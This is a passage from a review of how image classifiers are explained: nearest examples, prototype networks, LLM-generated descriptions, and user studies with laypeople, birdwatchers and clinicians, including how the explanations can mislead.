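The parachute is much closer because the sky fills most of the picture and the formula treats all channels alike, whereas the CNN multiplies each channel by a weight when it computes a class score. If the weights for "ibex" were 0.1, 0.1 and 3, and we multiplied the channels by them before comparing pictures, the cosine would be 0.99 for the ibex on the rock and 0.16 for the parachute. Neighbours found without weights can therefore resemble the picture in ways that hardly affected the prediction. Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, try to avoid this by extracting weights from the CNN and using them in the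 search.

Weighting doesn't help if people can't see the shared features, such as the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied. Two pictures of lemons may be neighbours because of such a pattern, but the user will assume the yellow skin is the reason.

### Errors that look "less incorrect"

Kenny and colleagues ran three user studies with a CNN that recognises handwritten digits. Participants judged its right and wrong answers, with or without nearest examples, at error rates from 3% to 60%. The examples only changed how participants saw the errors, which they rated as "less incorrect". The examples did not increase trust in the system, and trust fell once 3% or more of its answers were wrong. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which probably describes two of the same studies, had 349 participants.

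This result can be read in two ways. If a badly written 7 gets the label "1", showing the user three training digits that look just like it and are labelled "1" makes the mistake easier to understand. But if the user has to decide whether to accept the answer, the same examples push them towards accepting a wrong one. The participants could at least check the label by reading the digit themselves, but someone using a CNN to identify an unfamiliar bird can't check its answer that way.

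Marking the relevant region may make people see the network's answers as slightly more correct. In *Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023), participants rated the correctness of answers on ambiguous pictures at 3.04 when boxes marked the matching parts and 2.83 without the boxes.

### Matching parts instead of whole pictures

Nguyen and colleagues tested nearest examples on pictures of birds and also built classifiers that compare parts of pictures. These classifiers start with the 50 nearest training pictures, divide each picture into a 7×7 grid of patches, and look for patches that correspond to patches in the new picture. They then rank the 50 pictures again by their five best pairs of patches and predict the most common label among the top 20. The user sees up to five training pictures with boxes around the matched patches. The neighbours determine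 the prediction, so they are not a post-hoc explanation. In the ibex picture, one of these classifiers matched mostly parts of the animal and got the label right.

About 60 people tested each kind of explanation on each of two image collections, ImageNet and CUB, which covers 200 bird species. Each person saw 30 pictures with the model's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. The researchers drew the pictures from a pool in which half the labels were wrong.

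| What users saw | Birds, all pictures | Birds, label wrong | ImageNet, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 65.5% | 41.2% | 81.6% |
| Nearest pictures | 64.8% | 33.2% | 75.8% |
| Pictures with matched parts (CHM-Corr) | 69.7% | 53.5% | 77.2% |
| The same pictures without the boxes | 65.7% | – | 77.6% |

With birds, users who saw the nearest pictures rejected only a third of the wrong labels, fewer than users who saw no explanation. The averages imply that they accepted about 96% of the correct labels, so they accepted most labels, right or wrong. This is understandable, because the nearest pictures look like the new one whether or not the label is right. The boxes helped users reject wrong labels but also led them to reject a few more correct ones.

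On ImageNet, users with no explanation did best. Each classifier made different mistakes, and some may have been easier to spot, which makes this comparison less reliable. The comparison between the last two rows is fairer because only the boxes differ. The boxes added four points for birds and made no significant difference on ImageNet, where most people already know the objects.

The matched patches are not always parts that a birdwatcher would name, and they sometimes lie entirely outside the bird. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the five automatically chosen patches with ones centred on body parts such as the beak, wing and tail, accuracy fell from 83.3% to about 81.5%. Using 15 body parts did not close the gap.

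All these examples come from the predicted class, so users never see the alternatives. *PCNN* (2023) instead shows the nearest picture from each of several likely classes, letting users compare, for example, two similar flycatchers.

### How ProtoPNet compares parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built comparison with training images into the network itself. Their network, ProtoPNet, learns a fixed set of *prototypes*, which are stored parts of training images, and classifies a new picture by how closely its parts match them.

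1. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the picture into a 7×7 grid of cells, each with 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
2. The network has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species, and each prototype is a list of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance from each prototype to all 49 cells.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity score and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
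4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

If z is a cell and $p_j$ is prototype j, steps 3 and 4 are

$$g_j=\max_z\,\log\frac{\|z-p_j\|^2+1}{\|z-p_j\|^2+\varepsilon},\qquad s_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,g_j$$

where ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2. Squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 score 4.6, 2.4 and 0.7, so the score drops steeply at first.

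In one example, the network correctly classified a picture of a red-bellied woodpecker. The bird's head scored 6.499 against a prototype of that species' head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 to the score for that species. The user sees the new picture, the two prototypes, the matched regions and the numbers.

Training pulls at least one cell in each picture towards a prototype of the right species and pushes the others away from prototypes of the wrong ones. The weights start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for all others. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on arguments like "it's a sparrow because it isn't a woodpecker". Training also replaces each prototype, which would otherwise be only a list of numbers, with the nearest cell from a real training picture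 of its species, so that it can be shown as a picture.

ProtoPNet is therefore interpretable by design from step 2 onwards. Unlike post-hoc neighbours, its explanation shows comparisons that determine the answer. But step 1 is an ordinary CNN, and the comparisons use the numbers it produces. A small distance means that two lists of numbers are alike, and the user has to trust that the pictures are alike for the same reason. The boxes can also mislead, because a cell high up in a CNN can depend on a much larger area of the picture than the box drawn around it.

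### A head that matches a stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if patches that are similar for the network also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on three ProtoPNets trained on bird images.

For the first test, they took a correctly classified picture in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for people to notice, so that the match moved elsewhere. In one case, the prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the head had received. The network still named the right species, so a user who looked only at the answer would have noticed nothing wrong.

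In the second test, which involved no deliberate attack, Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training pictures as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from two sources. They then gave the trained networks compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test pictures. The two versions look nearly identical, but the similarity scores dropped sharply without the compression, and accuracy dropped too. The networks had learned a shortcut, using traces of compression to narrow the answer down to half of the species. The explanation still showed one bird's head next to another's, so a user could not tell from it that compression mattered.

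The first test shows only that a mismatch is possible, and Hoffmann and colleagues say that this is not very surprising, given what researchers already knew about adversarial examples. The second test is more worrying for medical images, which often come from different machines. Hoffmann and colleagues don't reject prototypes in general. They found that training on altered pictures made the matches more stable but reduced accuracy. *PIP-Net* (2023) suggests that the mismatch arises because earlier models organise their prototypes only by class, so nothing in training requires two matching patches to look alike.

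### What people see in the matches

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, measured how often ordinary pictures have this problem. They trained ProtoPNet and five later models on pictures of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and similar animals, and had online workers judge the results. They used Ghorbani and colleagues' ACE as a baseline.

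In one experiment, workers saw two prototypes and chose the better one, both or neither. A good prototype had to mark a relevant part of the object and nothing else. In another experiment, workers saw two pairs, each showing a prototype and the region it had matched in a new picture. They chose the pair in which the prototype and the region were conceptually closer, or both pairs or neither.

| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar |
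|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% |
| ACE (baseline) | 53.3% | 30.6% |

The two columns show little relation to each other. Nearly all of TesNet's prototypes were clear pictures of a recognisable part, but workers accepted fewer than half of its matches. This supports Hoffmann and colleagues' argument with unaltered images. The exact percentages depend on the format, because some workers may have chosen the better pair even when both were acceptable. ACE's score also suggests that the test is strict, since people found ACE's segments coherent in Ghorbani and colleagues' easier test.

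In a third experiment, workers saw the ten strongest prototypes for a picture, each with its class number and a confidence level, and guessed which class the model had chosen. The results seem much better, with 96% of guesses correct for ProtoPNet and 90% for Deformable ProtoPNet, but a worker could add up the confidence for each class number without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's answer. For ProtoPool, ten were enough for only 12% of bird pictures, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes were enough for only 39%.

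The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) reports that researchers don't yet consider part-prototype models a valuable alternative to post-hoc methods.

### Prototypes from an image generator

All of these methods need training pictures, which a hospital may not be allowed to share. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) generates the examples instead. It rotates the CNN's channels, as Bau and colleagues did, but looks for a rotation in which each new channel responds to one thing. It measures this with *purity*, which is the channel's strongest activation divided by the Euclidean length of the vector of all channels' activations at that position. If three channels have activations of 0, 3 and 4, the third has a purity of 4/5 = 0.8. The method alternately adjusts the rotation and the prompts for the image generator FLUX to raise the purity of the generated pictures. To explain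 a prediction, it picks the channels that added most to the class score and shows pictures generated for each.

The classifier's last layer undoes the rotation, so the predictions stay the same. Borycki and colleagues call this absolute faithfulness. It guarantees that they are explaining the right network, but not that the pictures show what its channels respond to. Each prompt starts from the name of a class, and FLUX can only draw what it has learned to draw, so the pictures may look more like ordinary objects than what the channels actually respond to.

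In the user study, participants chose which set of prototypes best matched a picture. On ImageNet they chose correctly 73% of the time with ProDG, compared with 57% for EPIC and 59% for InfoDisent, two methods that use real pictures. However, the study used only three ImageNet pictures. The results also seem to mix two kinds of average. The spreads for ProDG and EPIC (0.44 and 0.50) are typical of single right-or-wrong answers, while InfoDisent's (0.15) looks like the spread of each person's average over several answers.

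When participants ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision, the average ranks were close, at 1.85 for ProDG, 1.95 for InfoDisent and 2.20 for EPIC. The paper reports that the difference between ProDG and InfoDisent is significant and the larger one between ProDG and EPIC is not, which can't be right under the test it used. Participants also couldn't see the decision process, so they could only rank the methods by how convincing their pictures were.

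### From channels to sentences

When an explanation consists of examples, the user has to find the feature they share. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find this feature and write up the result. It first applies Achtibat and colleagues' concept relevance propagation to a VGG16 trained on ImageNet to find the five channels that contributed most to a prediction, with a heatmap and example pictures for each. GPT-4o, which accepts images as well as text, then works in three stages.

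1. **Label.** It receives a channel's example pictures, with the relevant regions highlighted, and describes the visual pattern they share.
2. **Contextualise.** It receives the original picture, the predicted class and its confidence, and the channel's label, heatmap and relevance. It explains how the pattern appears in the picture and how it relates to the prediction.
3. **Summarise.** It combines the five explanations into a short text in plain language. It no longer receives any pictures, and its instructions forbid adding new information.

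In the second stage, the prompt has GPT-4o make two classifications in order. GPT-4o first classifies how the label relates to the highlighted region. The region may show the labelled thing itself, share visual features with it, or show something that often occurs alongside it. If none of these applies, the channel has misidentified the region. GPT-4o then classifies the recognised thing as the predicted object, a part of it, part of its usual surroundings, or unrelated.

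For a lizard that the network labelled "American chameleon", the summary attributes 40.62% of the influence to "lizards", 21.35% to elongated shapes, 21.29% to green leaves or stems, 8.60% to scaly texture, and 8.14% to "circular holes or openings", which matched the lizard's eye. These figures add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the five selected channels' relevance. A reader could easily mistake them for shares of the whole prediction and conclude that nothing else in the network mattered.

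### What 21 volunteers thought

Kůr and colleagues made explanations for eight randomly chosen ImageNet pictures and asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations. The volunteers also saw the heatmaps and example pictures.

| Statement | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label describes a pattern shared by the example pictures | 78% | 10% | 11% |
| The description identifies the highlighted areas in the original picture | 61% | 13% | 26% |
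| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| That explanation is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% | 15% | 21% |
| The summary adds nothing to the concept descriptions | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| The summary is helpful | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| The summary is more helpful than the concept descriptions | 33% | 35% | 33% |

Respondents called the explanation useful in 92% of answers for the top channel, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four. The summaries were popular, but respondents preferred them to the separate descriptions in only a third of answers.

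The study measured how good the text seemed to volunteers, not whether it was faithful to the network. Volunteers didn't predict the network's answer on a new picture, and the study had no comparison group that went without the text. When volunteers accepted the label, the highlighted area and the concept's presence, they found the explanation useful 92% of the time. Kůr and colleagues count this as a strength, but a persuasive wrong explanation would produce the same result.

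### Fries, matchsticks and a cheeseburger

One of Kůr and colleagues' examples shows how that could happen. The network labelled a picture "cheeseburger", and the third most relevant channel had example pictures of things like wooden sticks, matchsticks and pipes. GPT-4o labelled this channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The channel's heatmap highlighted the French fries in the cheeseburger picture.

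At the second stage, GPT-4o wrote that fries are also long and lie side by side, and classed this as shared visual features. In such cases, the prompt's rules replace the recognised concept with whatever is in the picture, so "wooden sticks" became "French fries". GPT-4o added that fries are often served with cheeseburgers, and that this reinforced the model's confidence.

The evidence supports only the claim that a channel that responds to elongated parallel shapes responded to the fries and raised the cheeseburger score. The text replaces this feature with a reason that a person might give. Nobody tested whether the channel can distinguish fries from matchsticks, and its example pictures suggest that it can't.

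The human reason may still be partly true. If many training photographs of cheeseburgers include fries, this could be why training connected a stick-like channel to that class. But someone who believes that the network recognised fries would expect the cheeseburger score to fall if a bundle of pencils replaced the fries, while someone who knows that the channel responds to parallel shapes would expect the score to change much less. The second person would be less surprised if a stack of planks raised the score.

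The prompt allows GPT-4o to report that a channel has nothing to do with the prediction. But if the labelled thing isn't in the picture, the prompt also instructs GPT-4o to check whether it often occurs with the object. GPT-4o has already been given the predicted class, and a capable language model can find some connection between almost any two things. A useful check would be to give it the wrong class, or a channel that played no part in the prediction, and see whether it still produces a sensible reason. This would apply the idea behind Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests for heatmaps to written explanations.

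### Checking whether the sentences are true

A written explanation can be wrong because it misdescribes a heatmap, score or channel, or because the heatmap, score or channel it describes doesn't match what the network computes.

Recent work on tabular data checks for the first kind of error. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) turns SHAP values into prose, extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from it, and compares them with the original table. Any mismatch goes back to the language model for correction. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) uses similar measures and cites evidence that language models sometimes reverse the sign of SHAP values that seem counterintuitive. As with the fries, the error brings the text closer to what people would expect. But the cheeseburger explanation would probably pass this check, since it reported the right region and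 direction of influence and changed only what the channel stood for.

Detecting the second kind of error requires testing the network's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict a model's answers to related inputs, which is close to simulatability. It finds that language models' explanations of their own answers do help. However, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) finds that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but not guaranteed to be faithful, and notes that they change with the prompt and the model that writes them.

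For pictures, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, test whether the things an explanation mentions affect the model's answer. They ask a model a question about a picture, extract the visual concepts from its explanation, edit those concepts in the picture with an image generator, and check whether the answer and the explanation change as they should. On 120 examples, they found substantial gaps between the concepts that several models cited and those that affected their answers. These models answer questions in words and explain their own answers, so we can infer little from the result about how often GPT-4o misdescribes a CNN. But the same procedure would work on the cheeseburger, by replacing the fries with pencils, running the CNN again and comparing the scores.

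Other researchers try to tie the text to the network's computation from the start. *TextCAM* (2025) generates text from the same channel weights that produce a class activation map, the kind of heatmap that Grad-CAM generalises. *CAuSE* (2025) explains classifiers that take both pictures and text. It gives its language model the classifier's internal activations and trains a copy of the classifier's final layers to recover the prediction from the explanation. Training the language model on example explanations alone gave poor faithfulness. Recovering the prediction is a weak requirement by itself, though, because an explanation that only named the class could meet it.

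*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) reverses LLEXICORP's order by choosing the names first. A language model lists likely concepts for each class, such as pointy ears and whiskers for "cat", and CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, locates them in the pictures. The method breaks down the classifier's activations using these fixed concepts. When it learned the concepts from the activations instead, classification accuracy stayed the same but the explanations became much less faithful. Fixing the names prevents the text from changing a channel's meaning afterwards, but it limits explanations to concepts that a language model would associate with the class. For "cheeseburger", the list might well include French fries but would be unlikely to include parallel sticks.

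## What users understand, prefer and do with explanations

The volunteers who rated LLEXICORP's sentences mostly liked them, but an explanation that people like may not help them. User studies measure four different things and often treat them as one. *Stated preference* is which explanation people like, choose or say they trust. *Simulatability* is how well people can predict the model's output. *Error spotting* is the share of the model's wrong predictions that people reject. *Joint accuracy* is how often the person and the model together reach the right answer.

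A user who spots more of a model's errors can still make fewer correct decisions. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 pictures. A user who accepts every prediction makes 80 correct decisions and spots no errors. A second user rejects 15 of the 20 wrong predictions but also 25 of the 80 correct ones, so she spots 75% of the errors but makes only 70 correct decisions. If half of the predictions were wrong and both users rejected predictions at the same rates as before, the first would make 50 correct decisions and the second about 72. Most experiments include far more wrong predictions than a working system would make, which favours sceptical users.

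### Four kinds of explanation on the same tasks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 online workers each, 950 people in all. Grad-CAM explains an ordinary CNN after training. The other three, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree, are interpretable by design. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches and shows it as a heatmap. ProtoTree classifies a picture through a series of yes-or-no questions about whether a given prototype appears in it.

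In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw four possible answers for one picture, each with an explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also picked the answer they thought the model had chosen. The researchers hid the names of the predicted classes because anyone who sees a sofa labelled "sofa" can accept the label without looking at the explanation.

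The prototype models' full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests. The researchers therefore left out ProtoPNet's scores and weights, and asked participants to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree, which can have up to ten.

| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Found the right answer, model right | Found the right answer, model wrong | Found the model's answer, model wrong |
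|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – | – |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – | – |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 38.4% | 26.0% | 34.0% |

On average, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. If half of the predictions are wrong, the first two columns imply that people judged between 51% and 60% of all predictions correctly, which is not much better than chance.

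When users had to choose among four answers, they picked the right one about 40% of the time overall, compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy was about 49% when the model was right but only 29% when it was wrong, so the explanations helped less in the cases where users needed them most.

Grad-CAM's results on bird images depend heavily on the choice of measure. When the model was right, participants found the right answer more often with Grad-CAM than with any other method, but they also accepted the most wrong predictions with it. When the model was wrong, they could identify its answer 53.6% of the time but the right answer only 26.4% of the time, so they had some ability to predict the model's output but almost none to judge whether it was correct.

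People may be unable to tell what a model predicted from its heatmaps, even when the model computes its prediction directly from them. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so participants shown four maps only had to pick the reddest one to find the model's answer. On birds, they picked correctly 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong, apparently because the four maps looked so alike.

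Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance rates to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to take new evidence as support for what one already believes. The study can't establish this because it had no group that judged the predictions without explanations. With the class names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging. People may accept about 60% of a computer's predictions whatever explanation they see. The results do show that the explanations failed to make people suspicious of wrong predictions, which matters more to users than the cause.

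### Wanting explanations anyway

At the end of each study, participants learned how well they had done. Their ratings of their own understanding of the method then fell from 3.8 to 3.5, and several said they had expected to do better. The researchers then asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the model with explanations.

On average, participants wanted 6.2 extra percentage points of accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for a medium-risk use such as an automatic grocery checkout, and 10.9 for a high-risk use such as driving. An extra 10.9 points would mean about 11 fewer mistakes per 100 decisions. The participants' own results don't suggest that the explanations would have let them catch that many, though their reasons may have had little to do with catching mistakes. The question was also hypothetical, and people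 who had to face the extra mistakes might answer differently.

### Objections to HIVE's questions

Davoodi and colleagues, who ran their own tests of prototype models, criticise HIVE on several grounds:

- It asks people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, though one person's "somewhat similar" may be another's "very similar".
- It marks prototypes with rectangles, which can cover much more of the picture than the region that actually matched.
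- It takes for granted that each prototype makes sense by itself.
- It hides how strongly each prototype matched and sorts the prototypes by class, whereas the model weighs them all together.
- It covers only two prototype models and one dataset for them.

The first objection applies to the agreement task and the similarity ratings, but not to the distinction task, in which people chose one of four answers. Kim and colleagues concluded from the similarity ratings that people and the models judge similarity differently; for ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. Davoodi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about similarity with their own, simpler questions.

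The fourth objection is more serious, as user studies of ProtoPNet show. HIVE hid the strength of each match, and participants chose the right answer 54.5% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the match strengths, and they nearly always identified the model's answer, but they could do so without the pictures. Neither result measures how well people understand ProtoPNet from the image patches it compares.

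### Heatmaps against nearest examples

In 2020, Jeyakumar and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare explanation methods for pictures, text, sound and sensor data. The workers said they preferred explanations that showed training examples in every case except judging the sentiment of a text. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) measured how accurate people and the model were together, rather than what people said they preferred, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*.

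In one study, 320 laypeople judged whether labels from ResNet-34, a CNN trained on ImageNet, were right. Everyone saw the picture, the label, the network's confidence, a short definition and three random photographs of the predicted class. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were closest to the picture being judged. A control group saw a map of the most eye-catching object, which a separate program had made without using the classifier. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third came from adversarial examples.

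| What users saw in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation (finds the few pixels that best preserve the score) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Examples worked best on ImageNet, significantly better than Grad-CAM. If the network mistakes another bird for a lorikeet, showing three real lorikeets next to it makes the difference in plumage obvious. On dog images, examples did significant harm because the nearest ones often showed a breed that a layperson can't tell from the right one.

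The dog result reverses when the mix of pictures changes. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and weighted the remaining pictures by how common each type is in the full dataset, users who saw examples made the right decision about 82.9% of the time. This was better than every other group and the 81.1% achieved by a simple rule that accepts a label when the network's confidence is high enough. The result reversed because examples make people more willing to accept a label, not because the examples became more informative. That willingness helps when most labels are right and hurts when two thirds are wrong.

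Users also did better with heatmaps on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They beat the confidence rule by six to eight points, while users with only the label and confidence beat it by four. But the eye-catching-object map contained no information about the classifier, and its users' gain was in the same range, so it can't have come from insight into the network. Perhaps any map that draws attention to the object makes people look at it more carefully.

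The scores that developers use to compare heatmaps did not predict users' accuracy. One common score measures how well a heatmap overlaps the box that people have drawn around the object. Its correlation with users' accuracy was 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero in the other cases.

### Sketches against heatmaps

A newer format is meant to show what matters in a region as well as where the region is. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains a picture with a drawing of 24 curved strokes. For a face, the model predicts concepts such as a raised eyebrow or a dropped jaw and uses Grad-CAM to locate them. It picks out lines from those parts of the photograph, then adjusts the strokes until the drawing is similar, as measured by CLIP, to both the photograph and the predicted label. The version for faces used Grad-CAM adapted for transformers, and a later version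 for skin lesions used a small CNN, ResNet18.

In a think-aloud study, 19 students described how they understood each format. They found heatmaps without the photograph unhelpful because the blobs showed nothing of the face. They liked how the sketches brought out fine wrinkles, though some missed the direction of the gaze and others found the fainter lines distracting.

In a second study, 176 online participants saw each image for 33 to 167 milliseconds and named the expression. At the shortest exposure, they did better with sketches than with photographs. At longer exposures, sketches were better than every format except the photograph for recalling which facial movements were present, and heatmaps were the worst.

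This comparison puts heatmaps at a disadvantage because they are normally overlaid on the picture. Zhang and colleagues also tested an overlaid version, which did better than the bare heatmap but still worse than the sketch for recalling facial movements. They think this version has an unfair advantage because it reveals part of the photograph.

More importantly, participants named the expression they saw in the drawing. They did not predict the network's answer, judge whether it was right or say how satisfied they were, so the study used none of the four measures. A sketch that is quick to read could even make errors harder to spot. If the network labels an angry face "happy", the procedure pulls the drawing towards that label, and a viewer might see a smile that isn't in the photograph. Zhang and colleagues leave error spotting to future work.

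For skin lesions, the researchers turned off this pull towards the label, because CLIP was not trained on medical data. Ten laypeople used the four-sign checklist for suspicious moles to examine photographs with the sketches drawn over them. They found that the strokes drew their attention to ragged borders and odd patches of colour, but one said the strokes took longer to understand than a plain outline.

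### What birdwatchers wanted

In all these studies, the researchers chose the task and then measured how well people did it. Sunnie Kim, who led the HIVE study, later asked users what they wanted an explanation for. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and recordings. The users ranged from new birdwatchers to ornithologists, and from people who had barely heard of AI to people who built it for a living.

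Participants were curious about nearly everything in a survey, but when asked how much effort they would make to find out, most said they wouldn't go far out of their way, and one preferred not to "ruin the mystique". The exceptions were mainly people who worked with AI or had an unusually strong interest in birds. Everyone, however, wanted information that would help them use the app better, such as when it tends to fail, how confident it is, and which of several birds singing at once it has identified.

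The interviewers then showed participants three real identifications, one right and two wrong, with four kinds of mock-up explanation. Fourteen of the 20 wanted to use explanations to learn to identify birds themselves, which was the most common use and one that researchers rarely test. Seven mentioned deciding when to trust the app, and four wanted to know how to take a photograph that the app would get right. People with a background in AI also wanted to send corrections to the developers.

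Prototypes were the favourite, again with 14 of the 20 participants, who said birdwatchers think and teach one another by matching a wing to a wing. Participants also liked lists of concepts, but the numbers put some beginners off, and "long beak" and "white body" were too vague for experienced birders, who talk about wingbars and rumps. Half complained that the heatmaps were too coarse, often saying they just highlighted the bird. Examples were easy to grasp, but many participants felt they didn't show which features mattered.

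The mock-ups were not based on how Merlin works, as the interviewers made clear, so participants were choosing among ideal versions of each format, in which the matched parts really do correspond. With working prototype models, people reject most of the matches, and in HIVE they accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. The interviews are good evidence that people want explanations in terms of parts, but they are no evidence that current prototype models provide them.

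One participant said that a convincing explanation of a misidentification would teach beginners something false. Another feared that it would make users more confident in the wrong answer, which they would then submit as data that the app might learn from.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Doctors who examine a patient have their own evidence and a professional reason to doubt a bad explanation. American regulators have relied on this. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the Food and Drug Administration's guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

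In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw heatmaps. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

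| | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, and the difference was not statistically significant. This should be an ideal case for a heatmap, because a clinician needs no knowledge of AI to see that a pneumonia detector should not rely on bone density.

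The confidence interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have made things slightly worse or undone more than half of the damage, but Jabbour and colleagues can rule out that they undid all of it. Selvaraju and colleagues did use heatmaps to trace a gender bias in their doctor-and-nurse classifier, but they were researchers looking for a fault, with the training data at hand. A clinician diagnosing a patient is looking for an illness and sees one heatmap at a time.

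### Reasons in the dermatologist's own terms

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes how a heatmap can mislead an expert. If it highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist might look there, find a suspicious feature and assume that the network detected it too. But the heatmap shows only where the network's evidence came from, and the network may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same spot. Experts may be more prone to this mistake than laypeople because they know more features that could be in the highlighted region.

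Their system therefore explains its diagnoses in terms that dermatologists use. According to *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis*, 116 clinicians took part in the study. The system significantly increased clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the AI, compared with the same kind of support without explanations. Chanda and colleagues also measured accuracy but do not report a gain in it over the AI without explanations. Greater confidence without greater accuracy may not benefit patients.

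*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 follow-up, did find a gain in accuracy. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 pictures of melanomas and harmless moles while a device tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with AI alone, or roughly half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist over the 16 pictures. They also looked at more points in the picture when they disagreed with the system, which suggests that they did not simply defer to it.

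The experiments don't establish that named reasons succeed where heatmaps fail, because they differ in more than the format of the explanation. Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians a model built to mislead them, whereas the dermatologists used one built to help. Nobody has yet tested the dermatologists' system with a biased network.

### Laypeople and experts

An "expert" may know the subject, such as birds or lungs, or know neural networks, and these two groups want different explanations. Among Merlin's users, those who worked with AI found all four formats intuitive, and some asked for more numbers, while several who knew little about AI found the numbers in the concept lists overwhelming. Experienced birders wanted more precise words. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction.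 Engineers can easily read a ranking of influential variables, but doctors or road-safety managers given the same ranking want to know why one variable matters more than another, what would happen if they intervened, and whether the data are valid in their own circumstances. None of the formats tested here answers the last question.

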